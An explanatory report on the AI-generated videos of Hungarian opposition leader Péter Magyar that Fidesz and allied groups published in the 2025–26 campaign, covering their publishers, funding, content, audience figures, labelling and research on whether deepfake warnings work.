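# AI-generated videos of Péter Magyar from Fidesz and its allies, 2025

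## Who made AI videos of Péter Magyar, and why in 2025?

In 2025 Fidesz, then Hungary's governing party, published AI-generated videos of Péter Magyar, the leader of the opposition Tisza party. Fidesz politicians and several allied groups did the same. A parliamentary election was due on 12 April 2026. Some of the videos were plain fantasy, others altered real footage, and in one Magyar appeared to announce pension cuts.

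Magyar, a lawyer born in 1981, joined Fidesz in 2002, held a series of state posts and was married until 2023 to Judit Varga, a justice minister under Viktor Orbán. In February 2024 Hungarians learned that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man who had helped cover up sexual abuse at a state-run children's home. Novák resigned, and Varga, who had countersigned the pardon, left politics. Within hours Magyar announced he was giving up his state positions and accused the government of corruption on a huge scale. That spring he took over Tisza, a tiny party with no seats, and in June it came second in the European Parliament election with nearly 30 percent of the vote.

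Tisza drew level with Fidesz during 2025 and then passed it. At the end of October, polls showed the opposition ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *Pro-Orban group buys out Hungary's most widely read tabloid*, though pollsters close to the government kept forecasting a Fidesz win. Tisza won, as the independent polls had indicated, taking 141 of the 199 seats to 52 for Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally. Magyar became prime minister on 9 May 2026.

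### How such videos are made

A generative video model is a program that learns from a very large collection of video clips with written descriptions. In the most common design, developers add random noise to the clips and train the program to remove it. To make a new clip, a user types a description, and the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until it has a few seconds of video that fit the description. The user can also supply a photograph, which is how a real politician's face gets into a scene that never happened.

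Altering real footage is the classic way to make a deepfake, a realistic recording that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The maker usually changes the voice, which a separate model can imitate from samples of the person's speech, and the mouth, which has to match the new words. The room, the clothes and most of the gestures stay as the camera recorded them. Viewers can often recognize a fully generated scene because the event is absurd, but altered footage offers fewer clues of that kind. A generated scene can lack those clues too, since a good model can also invent an ordinary speech at a desk.

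### The publishers

Fidesz published through its own pages, those of its parliamentary group, and Facebook groups for its supporters. Viktor Orbán founded one of these groups, Harcosok Klubja (Warriors' Club), and launched a wider set called the Digital Civic Circles, which he presented as a place for people tired of online hatred. Global Voices' *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary’s upcoming election* (2026) describes such groups as the source of most of the campaign's AI content. The article gives no count, and paid advertising carried many videos well beyond the groups' members, so its claim is better treated as an impression.

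Politicians also posted under their own names. *Fidesz and AI*, a survey of the campaign by the independent Hungarian news site Telex, lists two videos of Magyar from Máté Kocsis, who led the Fidesz parliamentary group. In one, Magyar cuts through the fence on the Serbian border. Balázs Orbán, Viktor Orbán's political director and campaign chief (the two are not related), posted AI images, usually with Magyar in them, as did the Fidesz politician Alexandra Szentkirályi. Gergely Gulyás, the minister who ran the Prime Minister's Office, also published AI videos. Viktor Orbán's signature appeared on an AI video in the Warriors' Club, but it targeted the "LGBTQ lobby" and did not show Magyar.

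The National Resistance Movement (Nemzeti Ellenállás Mozgalom, NEM), a campaign group, was the publisher with the advertising budget, which it used to promote its AI videos of Magyar on Facebook. Governing-party politicians founded it in December 2024 with pro-government media figures and influencers, according to Telex's *Hungarian pro-goverment movement conducts Europe's most expensive political ad campaign on YouTube*. NEM said on its website that it was resisting "foreign-paid political adventurers" who wanted to set up a puppet government.

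Influencers linked to Megafon, a network that trains and promotes pro-Fidesz voices on social media, also made AI videos of Magyar. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network gives the fullest account of those links in a comment to the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's content decisions (EFCSN, 2026). Almost 70 Fidesz candidates took social media training from Megafon before the 2024 local elections. Two of the "supported partners" named on Megafon's website, Olivér Hortay and Gábor Szűcs, ran for Fidesz in 2026.

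It is less clear whether István Szakács, the influencer whose video of Magyar reached the Oversight Board, belongs to Megafon. Its website does not list him as a partner, but the network has trained him, and in a 2023 interview he called himself a "team member" who was not one of its official faces. Asked how he earned money from social media, he said it was "a secret".

Fidesz is responsible for what its own channels and politicians post. NEM and Megafon shared a purpose and people with the party: politicians were among NEM's founders, and Fidesz candidates took part in Megafon's courses and were on its list of partners. *Propaganda machine* (2025), by the Hungarian investigative outlet Átlátszó, found that NEM's company had its registered address, free of charge, at a law firm that had once belonged to Bence Tuzson, the justice minister at the time. It is reasonable to infer that Fidesz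 commissioned or paid for particular videos from either group, but Átlátszó, Telex and EFCSN produced no instruction or bank transfer to prove it.

### The money

NEM's company looked far too small for what it spent. Politicians had helped start the movement, but Átlátszó found that the company had only one member, Bence Apáti, a pro-government media personality. He registered it in 2024 with capital of about 7,500 euros. Its first accounts showed total assets of 22.45 million forints (about 56,000 euros) and a profit of 19.4 million forints, but not who had supplied the income.

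By the middle of July 2025, the same company had spent about 32 million forints that month on Facebook and Instagram and about 70 million on six YouTube videos. Together, these sums were more than four times its balance sheet total a few months earlier. They do not include posters. Átlátszó could not find out how many NEM had put up, but estimated that even a small national campaign would have cost 107.5 million forints at the lowest market prices.

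Telex's figures were slightly different, at just over 40 million forints on each of the two platforms. Both outlets took their numbers from the companies' public advertising archives. The YouTube figures may differ because the outlets checked on different dates, or because NEM first classed its ads as business advertising, which Google's transparency rules do not cover, so the cost became visible only after the label changed to "political". Even on the lower figure, NEM was the biggest political advertiser on YouTube in the European Union over thirty days. Hungary's total for the period, 203,000 euros, roughly matched those of Germany, Romania, Italy and Belgium combined. Magyar said the campaign against him cost 100 million forints in a single day, but Telex could not check this because the price of the billboards was not public.

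These sums cover everything NEM promoted that summer, though they are often quoted as the price of the AI videos. NEM did advertise AI videos heavily that year, but the most expensive item, at around 24 million forints, was a cartoon that showed Magyar and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, as rubbish for the bin. Átlátszó calls it an animation and does not mention AI.

Neither outlet got an answer from NEM about where the money came from. Megafon's owner later bought NEM. Megafon itself was much larger, with 2025 revenue of 5.8 billion forints, which EFCSN converts to roughly 19 million dollars. The origin of that money is also unknown. Journalists have long suspected that some of it came from the state. In 2022 a Hungarian court ruled that the press could reasonably conclude that Megafon might have received public money, but it did not find that the state had paid Megafon.

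Until the pro-Fidesz campaign companies published their annual accounts, outsiders could only guess at their resources from what they spent on advertising. All of the companies had filed their figures for 2025 by 31 May 2026, according to Pitner (2026), in *Átnéztük a NER kampánycégeinek beszámolóit*, a report for the Hungarian weekly HVG. The accounts list billions of forints as "other income", a heading that does not identify the payer.

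The government of the time did little to clear up the suspicion of public funding. *Túlfeszített húr* (2026), a review by the Hungarian media monitor Mérték Médiaelemző Műhely, reports that the Prime Minister's Cabinet Office refused to give Átlátszó its data on state propaganda campaigns even after Hungary's supreme court had ruled for disclosure.

Before the 2022 election, a company called Aktuális ran costly attack ads on opposition leaders with money of unknown origin, then closed shortly before the vote. Its Facebook page became active again in March 2025 and began running ads against Magyar, spending about 50 million forints by the end of June. Meta's archive listed the sponsor as "Aktuális", although the company no longer existed.

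### From funny pictures to a flood

Government circles first tried AI images in 2023, and Telex described the results as "funny, harmless, and meaningless". Their use of AI increased sharply in the spring of 2025, and by summer both politicians' pages and NEM's advertisements were running AI videos of Magyar. The messages were older than the videos. Billboards in the 2018 campaign had shown opposition leaders with the slogan that they would tear down the border fence together, and Kocsis's video has much the same plot. Zsófia Fülöp, a journalist at the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz, told the BBC shortly before the 2026 vote that the ruling side had used AI before, "but now it's massive".

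Two people on the government's side objected to the practice at the time. László Palkovics, the government commissioner for artificial intelligence, said in a speech that an election should not be decided by who has more computing power and can make more fake stories. He said both sides had the means, and whether to use them was "more a matter of ethics". He wanted a code of ethics before the election and a bill to restrict political uses of AI.

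A week later an administrator of the Warriors' Club posted an AI video in which Ukrainian soldiers drag a man from his family and beat him to death. The Government Information Centre told Telex it was glad someone had made the video as a tribute to a Hungarian man who, it said, had died in Ukraine during forced conscription. Palkovics, who criticised such material at other times, also defended it at Tusványos, a summer festival where Fidesz politicians speak every year, saying everyone could see it was AI-generated.

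Balázs Németh, the spokesman of the Fidesz parliamentary group, used stronger language. On his morning talk show he called the flood of AI political videos life-threatening, predicted chaos and said something had to be done. He asked whether the campaign would come down to who had "better, more brutal, more believable, more realistic AI-generated videos". The leader of his own parliamentary group was among the people posting them. Telex supposed that Németh meant satirical channels that mocked Fidesz, which seems likely, though he does not appear to have said so. The videos continued after both statements.

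### Why 2025

Fidesz and its allies had a clear political reason to attack Magyar in 2025. According to Pitner, the unprecedented mobilisation of money and organisations began when Fidesz came to see Tisza as a serious threat. Global Voices adds that the online push began once it was clear that most younger voters, whom Fidesz wanted to win over, leaned towards Tisza.

It is less certain how frightened the party was. Mérték Médiaelemző Műhely accepts that Fidesz's conduct in 2025 can be read as a sign that it saw a real chance of losing, but points out that lower-ranking Fidesz figures interviewed on election night had plainly not expected defeat. A threat from Tisza explains why there were so many attacks but not why they used AI, for which there are three main possible explanations.

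One reason is cost, which made the surge possible but doesn't account for why Fidesz's side took up AI videos and its opponents largely did not. In Telex's made-up example, a fake that fools a tenth of the population takes one unit of effort, one that fools a quarter takes a hundred, and one that fools half takes a thousand, so it makes sense to produce a great many bad fakes. This fits the crude look of much of the material, and the fact that a politician's page could produce it as easily as a funded campaign group could. But the tools cost Tisza no more than they cost Fidesz, and Global Voices reports that Fidesz's opponents mostly campaigned on social media without AI content. Fidesz's side was not short of money either.

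Donald Trump's example may also have played a part. The increase in Hungary came just after the American president had posted an AI image of himself as pope and an AI video of Gaza with a golden Trump statue and a rain of dollar bills. Fidesz had copied him before. Telex, which draws the comparison, says it cannot tell imitation from coincidence, and the evidence is little more than a sequence of dates. The comparison does help explain the videos' tone. In the style of politics that Trump made familiar, a tasteless video succeeds if it outrages liberals, because their complaints spread it further, so a party that thinks this way has little reason to worry that its videos look crude.

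The last explanation is the loss of online political advertising, which Meta and Google stopped selling in the European Union in autumn 2025. This doesn't explain how the surge began, because the videos multiplied in the spring, and in July NEM was still buying advertisements faster than any other political advertiser on YouTube in the EU. It better explains the last months of the year, when a campaign that could no longer buy these advertisements needed posts that people would share for free. Telex had already judged in the summer that Fidesz's most successful AI content was the kind that mocked Magyar.

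## What did the videos show, and how many people saw them?

The videos of summer 2025 mostly made fun of Magyar. In Máté Kocsis's border-fence video, Magyar laughs loudly as he cuts the wire with pliers. In another video from Kocsis, Magyar looks at himself in a pocket mirror while Budapest's airport collapses behind him. NEM depicted him as a Ken doll and showed him waving a Pride flag beside two other opposition politicians, Klára Dobrev and Gergely Karácsony. It also showed him and Volodymyr Zelensky floating in a plastic bathtub down the Tisza, the river that shares its name with Magyar's party.

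Most of the jokes carried an accusation. The fence video implied that Magyar would let migrants in, the mirror video that he was too vain to notice a disaster, and the bathtub video that he and Ukraine's president were working together. Viewers did not have to believe the scenes were real for the videos to spread these accusations. Telex pointed out that the fence video's makers would be satisfied if viewers believed it, but also if word spread that such a video existed, or if people came away thinking that Magyar would do something like that.

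NEM bought tens of millions of Facebook views for its AI videos that summer, according to Telex. Telex did not give a figure for each video or any figure for Kocsis's posts, so it is unclear how many people saw each summer video.

Some of the material also reached people who never saw it on Facebook. One bathtub video, in which Magyar whistles a tune, came with a mock interview about a tax rise that Tisza supposedly planned. The reporter, interviewee and location were all AI-generated. Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025) reports that public television showed the interview on its news in September. Such interviews were common in NEM's output. In October the news agency AFP described NEM videos in which non-existent people voice outrage at Magyar's alleged plans, and counted only "a few" deepfakes of Magyar himself.

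### The charges of the autumn

By October the videos were mainly about what Magyar would do in office and whether he was fit to hold it. The best audience figures come from a study that Political Capital, a Budapest research institute, published two days before the election. The English edition is *Synthetic Influence*, and the Hungarian edition, which is fuller in places, is *AI-alapú manipuláció* (both by Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026). The institute picked videos that had reached many users or caused a lot of public argument, so its list overrepresents the successful ones and is not a full count of what Fidesz and its allies put out.

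The crudest charge was that Magyar was mentally ill. On 17 October NEM published a video of him in a psychiatric isolation room, wearing a straitjacket and muttering incoherently, which drew 7.4 million views. On 13 October the Fidesz parliamentary group had posted an altered recording in which he smashes a cardboard figure of Viktor Orbán, which drew 239,000 views. Gergely Gulyás made the same charge with a clip from the pro-government channel Hír TV. The presenter says he thinks Magyar has lost his mind, and the picture cuts to an AI-generated Magyar raging in front of a computer.

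NEM's video of 31 October was about conscription. In it, Magyar and Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, a former chief of the general staff who had become Tisza's defence expert, break into a young couple's home and take the young man away to be a soldier. Demény and colleagues put the video's views at 10 million.

This video also contains genuine footage of Ruszin-Szendi, cut in a way that reverses his meaning. He appears to say that "we should reintroduce mandatory military service", but the beginning of the sentence is missing. In full, he was saying that Hungary's situation did not call for conscription. Fidesz's youth wing had already used the same cut in a campaign that month, and the government later repeated the quotation in a pamphlet for pensioners. Lakmusz traced the edit, and *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a press brief from the European Digital Media Observatory, reports Lakmusz's findings.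 Viewers who recognized that the break-in was artificial could still have been misled by the quotation, because the recording of it was real.

The third charge was that Magyar took orders from abroad. On 28 November NEM published a video of him driving a car while Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, tells him from the passenger seat to steer towards war, Brussels and higher taxes. It reached 9.2 million views. Demény and colleagues treat it as part of the campaign around the government's "national consultation", a questionnaire for the public, so here NEM was echoing a state campaign as well as a party one.

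Two NEM videos had much larger audiences than any of these, but it is doubtful whether Magyar appears in either. The first, from 10 October, is a cartoon fairy tale with 28 million views. The second, from just before Christmas, drew 17 million views and shows a "Tisza Santa" leaving presents that harm every generation of a family. Both are part of the attacks on Tisza's supposed plans for pensions, taxes and conscription. Neither edition of the Political Capital study mentions Magyar as a character in either video, so it is safer to count them as AI videos against Tisza than as AI videos of Magyar.

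Two more videos featured Zelensky. Tisza's mobile app had suffered two leaks or thefts of data, and Fidesz used these to claim that Ukrainians had developed the app and passed its users' details to Kyiv. In Viktor Orbán's video of 11 October, Zelensky advertises the app and promises that everyone's data is safe with him. In NEM's video of 6 November, he tracks its users' movements live.

The table sets out the figures from Demény and colleagues for all nine. A dash means that they mention no advertising.

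| Date (2025) | Publisher | Content | Is Magyar in it? | Views | Paid advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October | NEM | Cartoon fairy tale | Not mentioned | 28 million | 6 ads, each reaching 600,000 to 1 million accounts |
| 11 October | Viktor Orbán | Zelensky presents Tisza's app | Not mentioned | 1.2 million | – |
| 13 October | Fidesz parliamentary group | Cardboard figure | Yes | 239,000 | – |
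| 17 October | NEM | Straitjacket | Yes | 7.4 million | 6 ads, each reaching 425,000 to 607,000 |
| 28 October | Balázs Orbán | Pension speech | Yes | 500,000 | – |
| 31 October | NEM | Conscription | Yes | 10 million | 30 ads |
| 6 November | NEM | Zelensky tracks app users | Not mentioned | 10 million | 12 ads, each reaching 400,000 to 640,000 |
| 28 November | NEM | Von der Leyen in the car | Yes | 9.2 million | 6 ads, each reaching 414,000 to 897,000 |
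| Before Christmas | NEM | Tisza Santa | Not mentioned | 17 million | 7 ads, reaching at least 1.9 million in all |

The nine videos received roughly 83 million views in total. About two thirds of those went to the four in which Magyar does not seem to appear, so the total is a poor measure of how many people watched a fake Magyar.

### The pension video

The video that caused the biggest dispute had one of the smallest audiences. On 20 October Viktor Orbán told parliament that Tisza and its experts wanted to raise taxes, scrap the utility price cuts and now tax pensions too, according to *PM Orban* (2025), an article in Magyar Nemzet, the main pro-government daily. Eight days later Balázs Orbán posted the video, in which Magyar seemed to confirm this, on his Facebook page.

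In the 38-second video, Magyar stands at a lectern and seems to say, among other things, that the pension system is too generous and that some pensions need to be taxed. In *Hungary's opposition leader to file criminal complaint over alleged deepfake video*, a Reuters report from the next day, Komuves (2025) wrote that Magyar appeared to say he would cut pensions. Political Capital counted about 500,000 views. EDMO names the video as one of the campaign's few realistic, and therefore more deceptive, AI videos.

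Magyar never said these things. Political Capital attributes the sentences to other people, whom it doesn't name. Its English edition describes them as individuals "associated with the party", while the Hungarian edition, whose wording is more specific and more favourable to Magyar, describes them as people with loose ties to it at most. The difference matters because a statement by a member of Tisza's leadership would be some evidence of what the party wanted, while a remark by an economist who had once spoken at a Tisza event would be almost no evidence.

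Magyar announced a criminal complaint. Balázs Orbán did not immediately answer questions from Reuters, but he replied on Facebook that Magyar wanted to "silence those who uncover their real intentions". His reply defended the message without addressing whether Magyar had spoken the words. The strongest argument for it is that somebody had said the sentences, and that voters had a legitimate interest in the views of people around a party that was leading in most polls.

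But Fidesz could have made that argument by quoting those people by name, so that viewers could judge how much their opinions counted. The video instead left out their names and presented their scattered remarks as a commitment from the party leader, which is much more serious for a pensioner to hear. Gábor Polyák, who heads the School of Media and Communication at Eötvös Loránd University, told Reuters that things became dangerous once a video showed Magyar saying what he never said.

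According to news reports, the court cases about Tisza's alleged plans dealt with two documents that pro-government media had presented as the party's own, not with the pension video. That is narrower than the account by Demény and colleagues, who write that a court later ruled the alleged plans to cut pensions, raise taxes and bring back conscription false. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, a post-election article by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, repeats the point about "austerity plans".

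One document was a memorandum dated 17 July 2025 that proposed higher taxes, supposedly from Tisza's "economic cabinet". In November, Magyar wrote on Facebook that a court had found against the news site Index, Magyar Nemzet and the tabloid Ripost for calling the memorandum genuine, according to XpatLoop's *Index Lied* (2025). But in Index's case, a court had first held in September that the site owed no correction because its article was opinion. The Budapest Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in December, and in January 2026 the Metropolitan Court ordered Index to publish a correction, according to Daily News Hungary's *Court ruling deals further blow to Fidesz campaign, Tisza leader Magyar claims*.

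The other document was a supposed 600-page economic programme. Index published it in November 2025, after the pension video, so it cannot have been the video's source. The Metropolitan Court ruled in January that the document had no connection with Tisza. By Magyar's account, the judges also found that some of the references Index cited were AI hallucinations. Index appealed, but after the election it published a correction required by a final ruling, admitting that nobody could draw conclusions from the document about Tisza's tax policy or wider economic plans, Daily News Hungary reported.

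The rulings removed the written evidence for the claim that Tisza was hiding a programme of tax rises. They did not cover what people around Tisza had said about pensions, which is where the video's sentences came from. The video is false regardless, because Magyar did not give the speech.

### Views are not people

A Facebook view is one play of a video, so the same person can add several views. In the Hungarian edition, Demény and colleagues mostly report how many times users "started" a video. Facebook plays many videos automatically as people scroll, so some of these views will have lasted only a second or two. Reach is a better guide to how many people saw something because it counts each account once, but for most of these videos it is available only for the advertisements.

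The Santa video is the only one with overall figures for both views and accounts reached. It had 17 million views, and its seven ads reached at least 1.9 million accounts, according to Meta's public advertising archive, the Ad Library. That is an average of at most about nine views per account. The true average was probably lower, because the 1.9 million excludes accounts that saw the video only outside the ads.

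Hungary had 8.1 million registered voters. If every account had belonged to a different voter, the ads would have reached a little under a quarter of them. That is a very large audience for one video in ten days, but much smaller than a reader might assume from the "17 million" figure.

The ads may have reached fewer than 1.9 million accounts. In the Hungarian edition, Demény and colleagues explain that they compiled the figure from Ad Library data. The archive lists reach separately for each ad, so an account shown two of the seven ads counts toward both. If the researchers simply added the seven figures, "at least" is too strong.

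The same problem makes it hard to tell how many people saw the other videos. The six ads for the straitjacket video each reached between 425,000 and 607,000 accounts. Their combined reach could be anywhere from about 607,000 accounts, if they all went to the same people, to almost 3.5 million, if no account saw more than one. Either total is compatible with 7.4 million views. Adding up reach across different videos would be even less reliable, since NEM was probably showing them to many of the same people.

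In a Political Capital telephone survey of 1,000 adults in late March 2026, 73 percent said they had seen political videos on social media that they believed were AI-made or manipulated. The question covered every party's videos from any time up to then, so it cannot show how many people had seen any particular video of Magyar. But because the survey counted people rather than views, it suggests that the high view counts did not come only from a small group of supporters watching repeatedly.

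### Paid and unpaid spread

NEM advertised all its AI videos, and they got far more views than everyone else's. The least watched NEM video in the table had 7.4 million views, while the most watched of the others, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's app video, had 1.2 million. The two app videos are fairly comparable because they told the same story within a month of each other, and NEM's had about eight times as many views.

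Advertising may not explain the whole gap, because the videos and the pages' followings also differed. A better test came in February 2026, when Viktor Orbán and NEM posted the same video of a telephone call from von der Leyen to Magyar. It got 1.8 million views on Orbán's page and 3.7 million on NEM's, where it was advertised. The advertised copy got only about twice the views, but this probably understates what advertising could do for a less prominent publisher, since a prime minister's page already has a large audience. Political Capital's total for each video does not separate paid from unpaid views. Demény and colleagues think the cartoon's style helped it as well as the ads. This is plausible, since its six ads do not look very different from the campaigns behind videos with a third of its views.

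AFP calculated that NEM spent more than 1.5 million euros on all its content on Facebook and YouTube between 15 June and mid-October. EDMO estimates that NEM spent at least 24 million forints, or about 62,000 euros, in the month after Meta's ban on political ads took effect on 6 October. NEM published the cartoon, the straitjacket video and the conscription video that month, and they drew about 45 million views in total. Even if NEM spent several times EDMO's minimum, it paid no more than a few euros per thousand views.

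Political Capital reports no advertising for the pension video. It found that AI videos by individual content creators typically had moderate reach. One of these, a video of Magyar that István Szakács made in November, later went to the Oversight Board (2026). View counts don't measure all of the pension video's effect. Magyar's response made it international news within a day, and anyone who read about the row learned of a video of Magyar promising to cut pensions, even if they never watched it.

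## Were viewers told that the videos were artificial, and could they tell?

In autumn 2025 the Hungarian government's position was that AI content in politics was acceptable if it was properly labelled, AFP reported. AFP also found realistic-looking videos and pictures that Viktor Orbán and his allies had posted without a clear label, and described NEM's videos of Magyar as "mostly unlabelled". Neither AFP nor Political Capital gave a count, so it is unclear how often the campaign broke the government's rule.

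Where labels existed, some were much easier to notice than others. The most visible was on Gergely Gulyás's clip of Magyar raging at a computer. Its maker put the words "AI-generated video" on the picture itself, so they stayed with the clip wherever people shared it.

Balázs Orbán relied on Facebook's own tag to label a video in which a Tisza activist sends people to Fidesz's stall. Telex saw no label and asked his office why. The office sent a screenshot with a small "MI-infó" ("AI info") tag next to the date. Facebook displayed the tag in its mobile app but not in a web browser. Browser users instead saw a note that the audio was "original". This only means that the sound does not come from another video, but viewers could easily take it as an assurance that the conversation was real. Telex thought the video was good enough to fool anyone unfamiliar with the typical flaws of AI footage.

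Other publishers put the notice in the caption. According to EFCSN, fact-checkers often found it at the very end, where users who don't click "see more" will miss it. The caption can also get lost when someone else posts the same video. In February 2026 Viktor Orbán wrote in his post that the telephone call from von der Leyen to Magyar was AI-generated. NEM posted the same video without saying so, according to Kansara and Pálfi's BBC article *AI videos fuel rhetoric as Orbán bids for four more years*. The missing notice probably misled few people, since Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video* describes a stylised scene with rain, lightning and a von der Leyen who speaks Hungarian.

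Fidesz once made the label part of its argument. In its February 2026 video of a soldier's execution, it told viewers that "the video is an AI video, but the war is really horrible", and that Magyar did not want them to see it.

It is unclear whether the pension video had a label. Demény and colleagues don't mention one, but they don't record labels consistently, so the omission is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

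Public television was worse than most of the Facebook pages at telling viewers what was artificial. In September, its news showed part of NEM's mock interview about Tisza's supposed tax rise without mentioning that the interview was artificial. Facebook users had at least seen it on a campaign group's page, whereas people watching the news had good reason to expect a real interview.

### The cardboard figure

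The Fidesz parliamentary group went further in October 2025 and removed an existing warning from a video. Magyar had been taking a life-sized cardboard cutout of Viktor Orbán on stage at some of his rallies. Someone added an AI-generated sequence to a genuine recording of one of these rallies, showing Magyar smashing the cutout near the edge of the stage.

Balázs Németh, the parliamentary group's spokesman, played the video on his talk show while interviewing a Hír TV journalist about Magyar. That summer he had called the flood of AI political videos life-threatening. Before playing this one, he announced with a smile that it was AI-generated, so his viewers knew it was artificial.

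On 13 October the parliamentary group posted an excerpt from the programme on Facebook. The excerpt left out the announcement and was edited to look as if Németh and his guest were discussing a real recording they had just watched. The group's only comment was that Magyar's nerves were wearing thin. Telex considered that this went further than earlier fakes, because the makers had altered something that really happened and presented the result as fact.

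The warning was probably left out deliberately, since the group's own spokesman had given it and whoever edited the excerpt had to cut around it. The edit hid the video's origin and also made the video more believable by showing two people in a studio who seemed to accept it as real.

AFP's Hungarian fact-checkers published an article on 17 November with a headline that called the video manipulated. By then the post had been up for five weeks and had probably already received most of its views.

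### "Everyone can see"

Government Commissioner László Palkovics said everyone could see that the videos were AI-generated, which Telex described as Fidesz's main argument. Telex said the comments under the videos proved him wrong. It believed Fidesz was aiming at people who would not notice or would not care, above all pensioners among its most loyal supporters. Comments can refute Palkovics's claim by showing that some viewers believed a video, but they are a poor guide to how many did, because most viewers never comment.

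Lakmusz, though a critic of the campaign, gives Palkovics more support. According to EFCSN's comment to the Oversight Board, Lakmusz found the vast majority of the AI content it came across before the election fairly easy to recognise, because either the style was unrealistic or the scene was plainly fictional. It generally did not fact-check such videos, since that would only have been stating the obvious. But its staff examine fakes for a living, and may find them easier to recognise than someone scrolling on a phone does.

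EFCSN counts István Szakács's video of Magyar among the borderline cases, because the picture was realistic but the gestures were exaggerated and the voice did not sound like Magyar's. According to the Oversight Board, 209 users reported the video to Meta in its first three weeks. Their reasons ranged from fraud to hateful conduct, so they had not necessarily believed the video was real.

When caught with doctored images, Megafon's influencers also said that these were just memes and that people joke around on the internet. That is a fair description of Magyar in a bathtub or as a Ken doll, but not of the pension video, which contains no joke, or of the cardboard figure, where the editors cut the line that told viewers it was a joke. EFCSN argues that satire should also be labelled if people could reasonably take it for real, and that a label does not spoil the joke.

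Labels only address deception, however, and some people objected to the videos for other reasons. Few viewers probably needed a label to know that NEM's video of Magyar in a straitjacket was artificial. Demény and colleagues object to it because it is dehumanising, and a label would not change that. Krekó and colleagues accept that parties will use AI routinely, and want the strictest treatment for deepfakes that mislead voters about what an opponent has said or plans to do. By that test, the pension video is among the worst of the campaign and the bathtub video is fairly harmless.

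### The opposition's own material

Magyar's standard was much the same as Palkovics's. He told AFP that AI was not a problem if its use was "clearly visible and obvious to everyone", and that anything else could be election fraud. He had himself posted an unlabelled AI photo of him in combat uniform, in a joking post about why he would not ally with the rest of the opposition. He and Palkovics disagreed about whether Fidesz's videos met the standard, and Magyar was clearly right about the cardboard figure.

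The pro-government side accused Magyar of manipulation too. In spring 2025 he shared a clip of Viktor Orbán supporting Ukraine's membership of the European Union, with a caption asking whether the prime minister ever told the truth. Hungarian Conservative's *Opposition Leader Magyar Caught Using Manipulated Video to Smear Orbán over Ukraine* pointed out that the clip was real but dated from 2016. The clip also left out Orbán's remark that membership was not on the agenda at the time. Two days before sharing it, Magyar had promised to make such falsifications a crime, after a pro-government influencer posted a picture of him with a Ukrainian flag pasted in.

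The charge of hypocrisy is fair, since the clip misled people about the date and left out a qualification. But it was not made with AI, and Viktor Orbán did say in 2016 that Hungary supported Ukrainian membership, whereas Magyar never said the sentences in the pension video.

The main user of AI video in the opposition was the Democratic Coalition, a smaller party that wanted to take the vote away from Hungarians living abroad. In early February 2026 Ellenszél, a news site with close links to the party, posted six very realistic AI videos. In each one, Hungarians abroad say that they will vote for Viktor Orbán or Fidesz, and the exchange ends in mocking laughter. Lakmusz's *Fearmongering with AI-generated videos, manipulated speeches and Péter Magyar's Trump moment* connects the videos to the party's campaign, which also exaggerated the growth in registered voters abroad.

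Like NEM's mock interviews, these videos used invented people to make a group or a policy look bad. Each had between 141,000 and 330,000 views by 10 March. All six together had fewer than two million, far below the count for any single NEM video in Political Capital's 2025 selection.

Some AI videos that seemed to help the opposition may not have come from it. EDMO describes a Facebook page of unknown origin that advertised AI videos apparently supporting a Democratic Coalition candidate, who said he had nothing to do with them. The ads targeted the constituency of Bence Tuzson, the justice minister. Demény and colleagues found several other deceptive advertising practices there, all of which benefited Tuzson.

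Voters' views on which party was more likely to use AI misleadingly depended heavily on the party they supported. The Publicus Institute interviewed 1,002 people by telephone between 10 and 18 November 2025, according to Telex's *Eight out of ten Hungarians consider campaign videos made with AI election* (2025). Overall, 40 percent named Fidesz and 14 percent named Tisza, but among Fidesz supporters 47 percent named Tisza, despite the large difference in what the two parties had published.

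### What viewers remembered

The best evidence on whether people could tell comes from Political Capital's telephone survey, which the pollster Medián carried out between 23 and 26 March 2026. Among the 73 percent who said they had seen AI-made or manipulated political videos, 52 percent had at some point been unsure whether they were watching real footage. Thirty-seven percent had believed a video and later learned that it was artificial or manipulated.

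The English summary by Demény and colleagues seems to give the 37 percent as a share of people who had seen such videos, while the Hungarian edition gives it as a share of "respondents". If the first reading is right, about 27 percent of all adults had believed a fake; if the second is, 37 percent had.

The figure also doesn't measure how many people the videos of Magyar deceived. It depends on memory. It is inflated by covering every party's videos and possibly non-political ones, but it also misses people who believed a fake and never found out. The survey doesn't show which error is larger.

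Among Tisza supporters, 88 percent said they had seen AI political videos, compared with 53 percent of Fidesz supporters. Fidesz supporters may have seen fewer of them, or they may have seen just as many and taken more of them for real. They rated their own ability to spot such videos at 3.2 out of 5 on average, while Tisza supporters rated theirs above 4. People aged 65 and over rated theirs below 3. This fits Telex's suspicion about older loyal voters, but people can misjudge their own ability, and Medián did not test anyone with actual videos.

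For that reason, the survey can't quite prove another of Political Capital's conclusions, that people overestimate their own ability to recognise AI videos. About 63 percent thought they could recognise them, but only 14 percent thought the average user could. It would be surprising if so many people were better than average, but only a test could show whether they are.

In the Medián survey, 90 percent of respondents called the use of AI-generated or manipulated videos in politics entirely unacceptable. Publicus had found earlier, in November, that 87 percent thought it was wrong for such videos to appear in a campaign. Its better-known result, that 81 percent considered their use election fraud, is less informative because the statement put to respondents was about "deceiving" voters with fake videos, which already implies wrongdoing.

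### Do warnings work?

Even a perfect label might not have stopped a video from influencing viewers. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They preregistered their hypotheses and made their own deepfakes so that no participant could have seen them before.

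In the second experiment, participants watched a fictional official, John Carter, apparently admit to taking a bribe. They then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". Ratings averaged −0.29 in a control group that saw a version in which background noise drowned out the confession, 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake with no warning, and 0.62 among those who first read that this particular video was a deepfake. The warning removed a little over 60 percent of the deepfake's effect on the ratings.

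The video influenced even some people who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received a warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. The third experiment, which used a video where a vegan influencer appears to confess to eating meat, had similar results.

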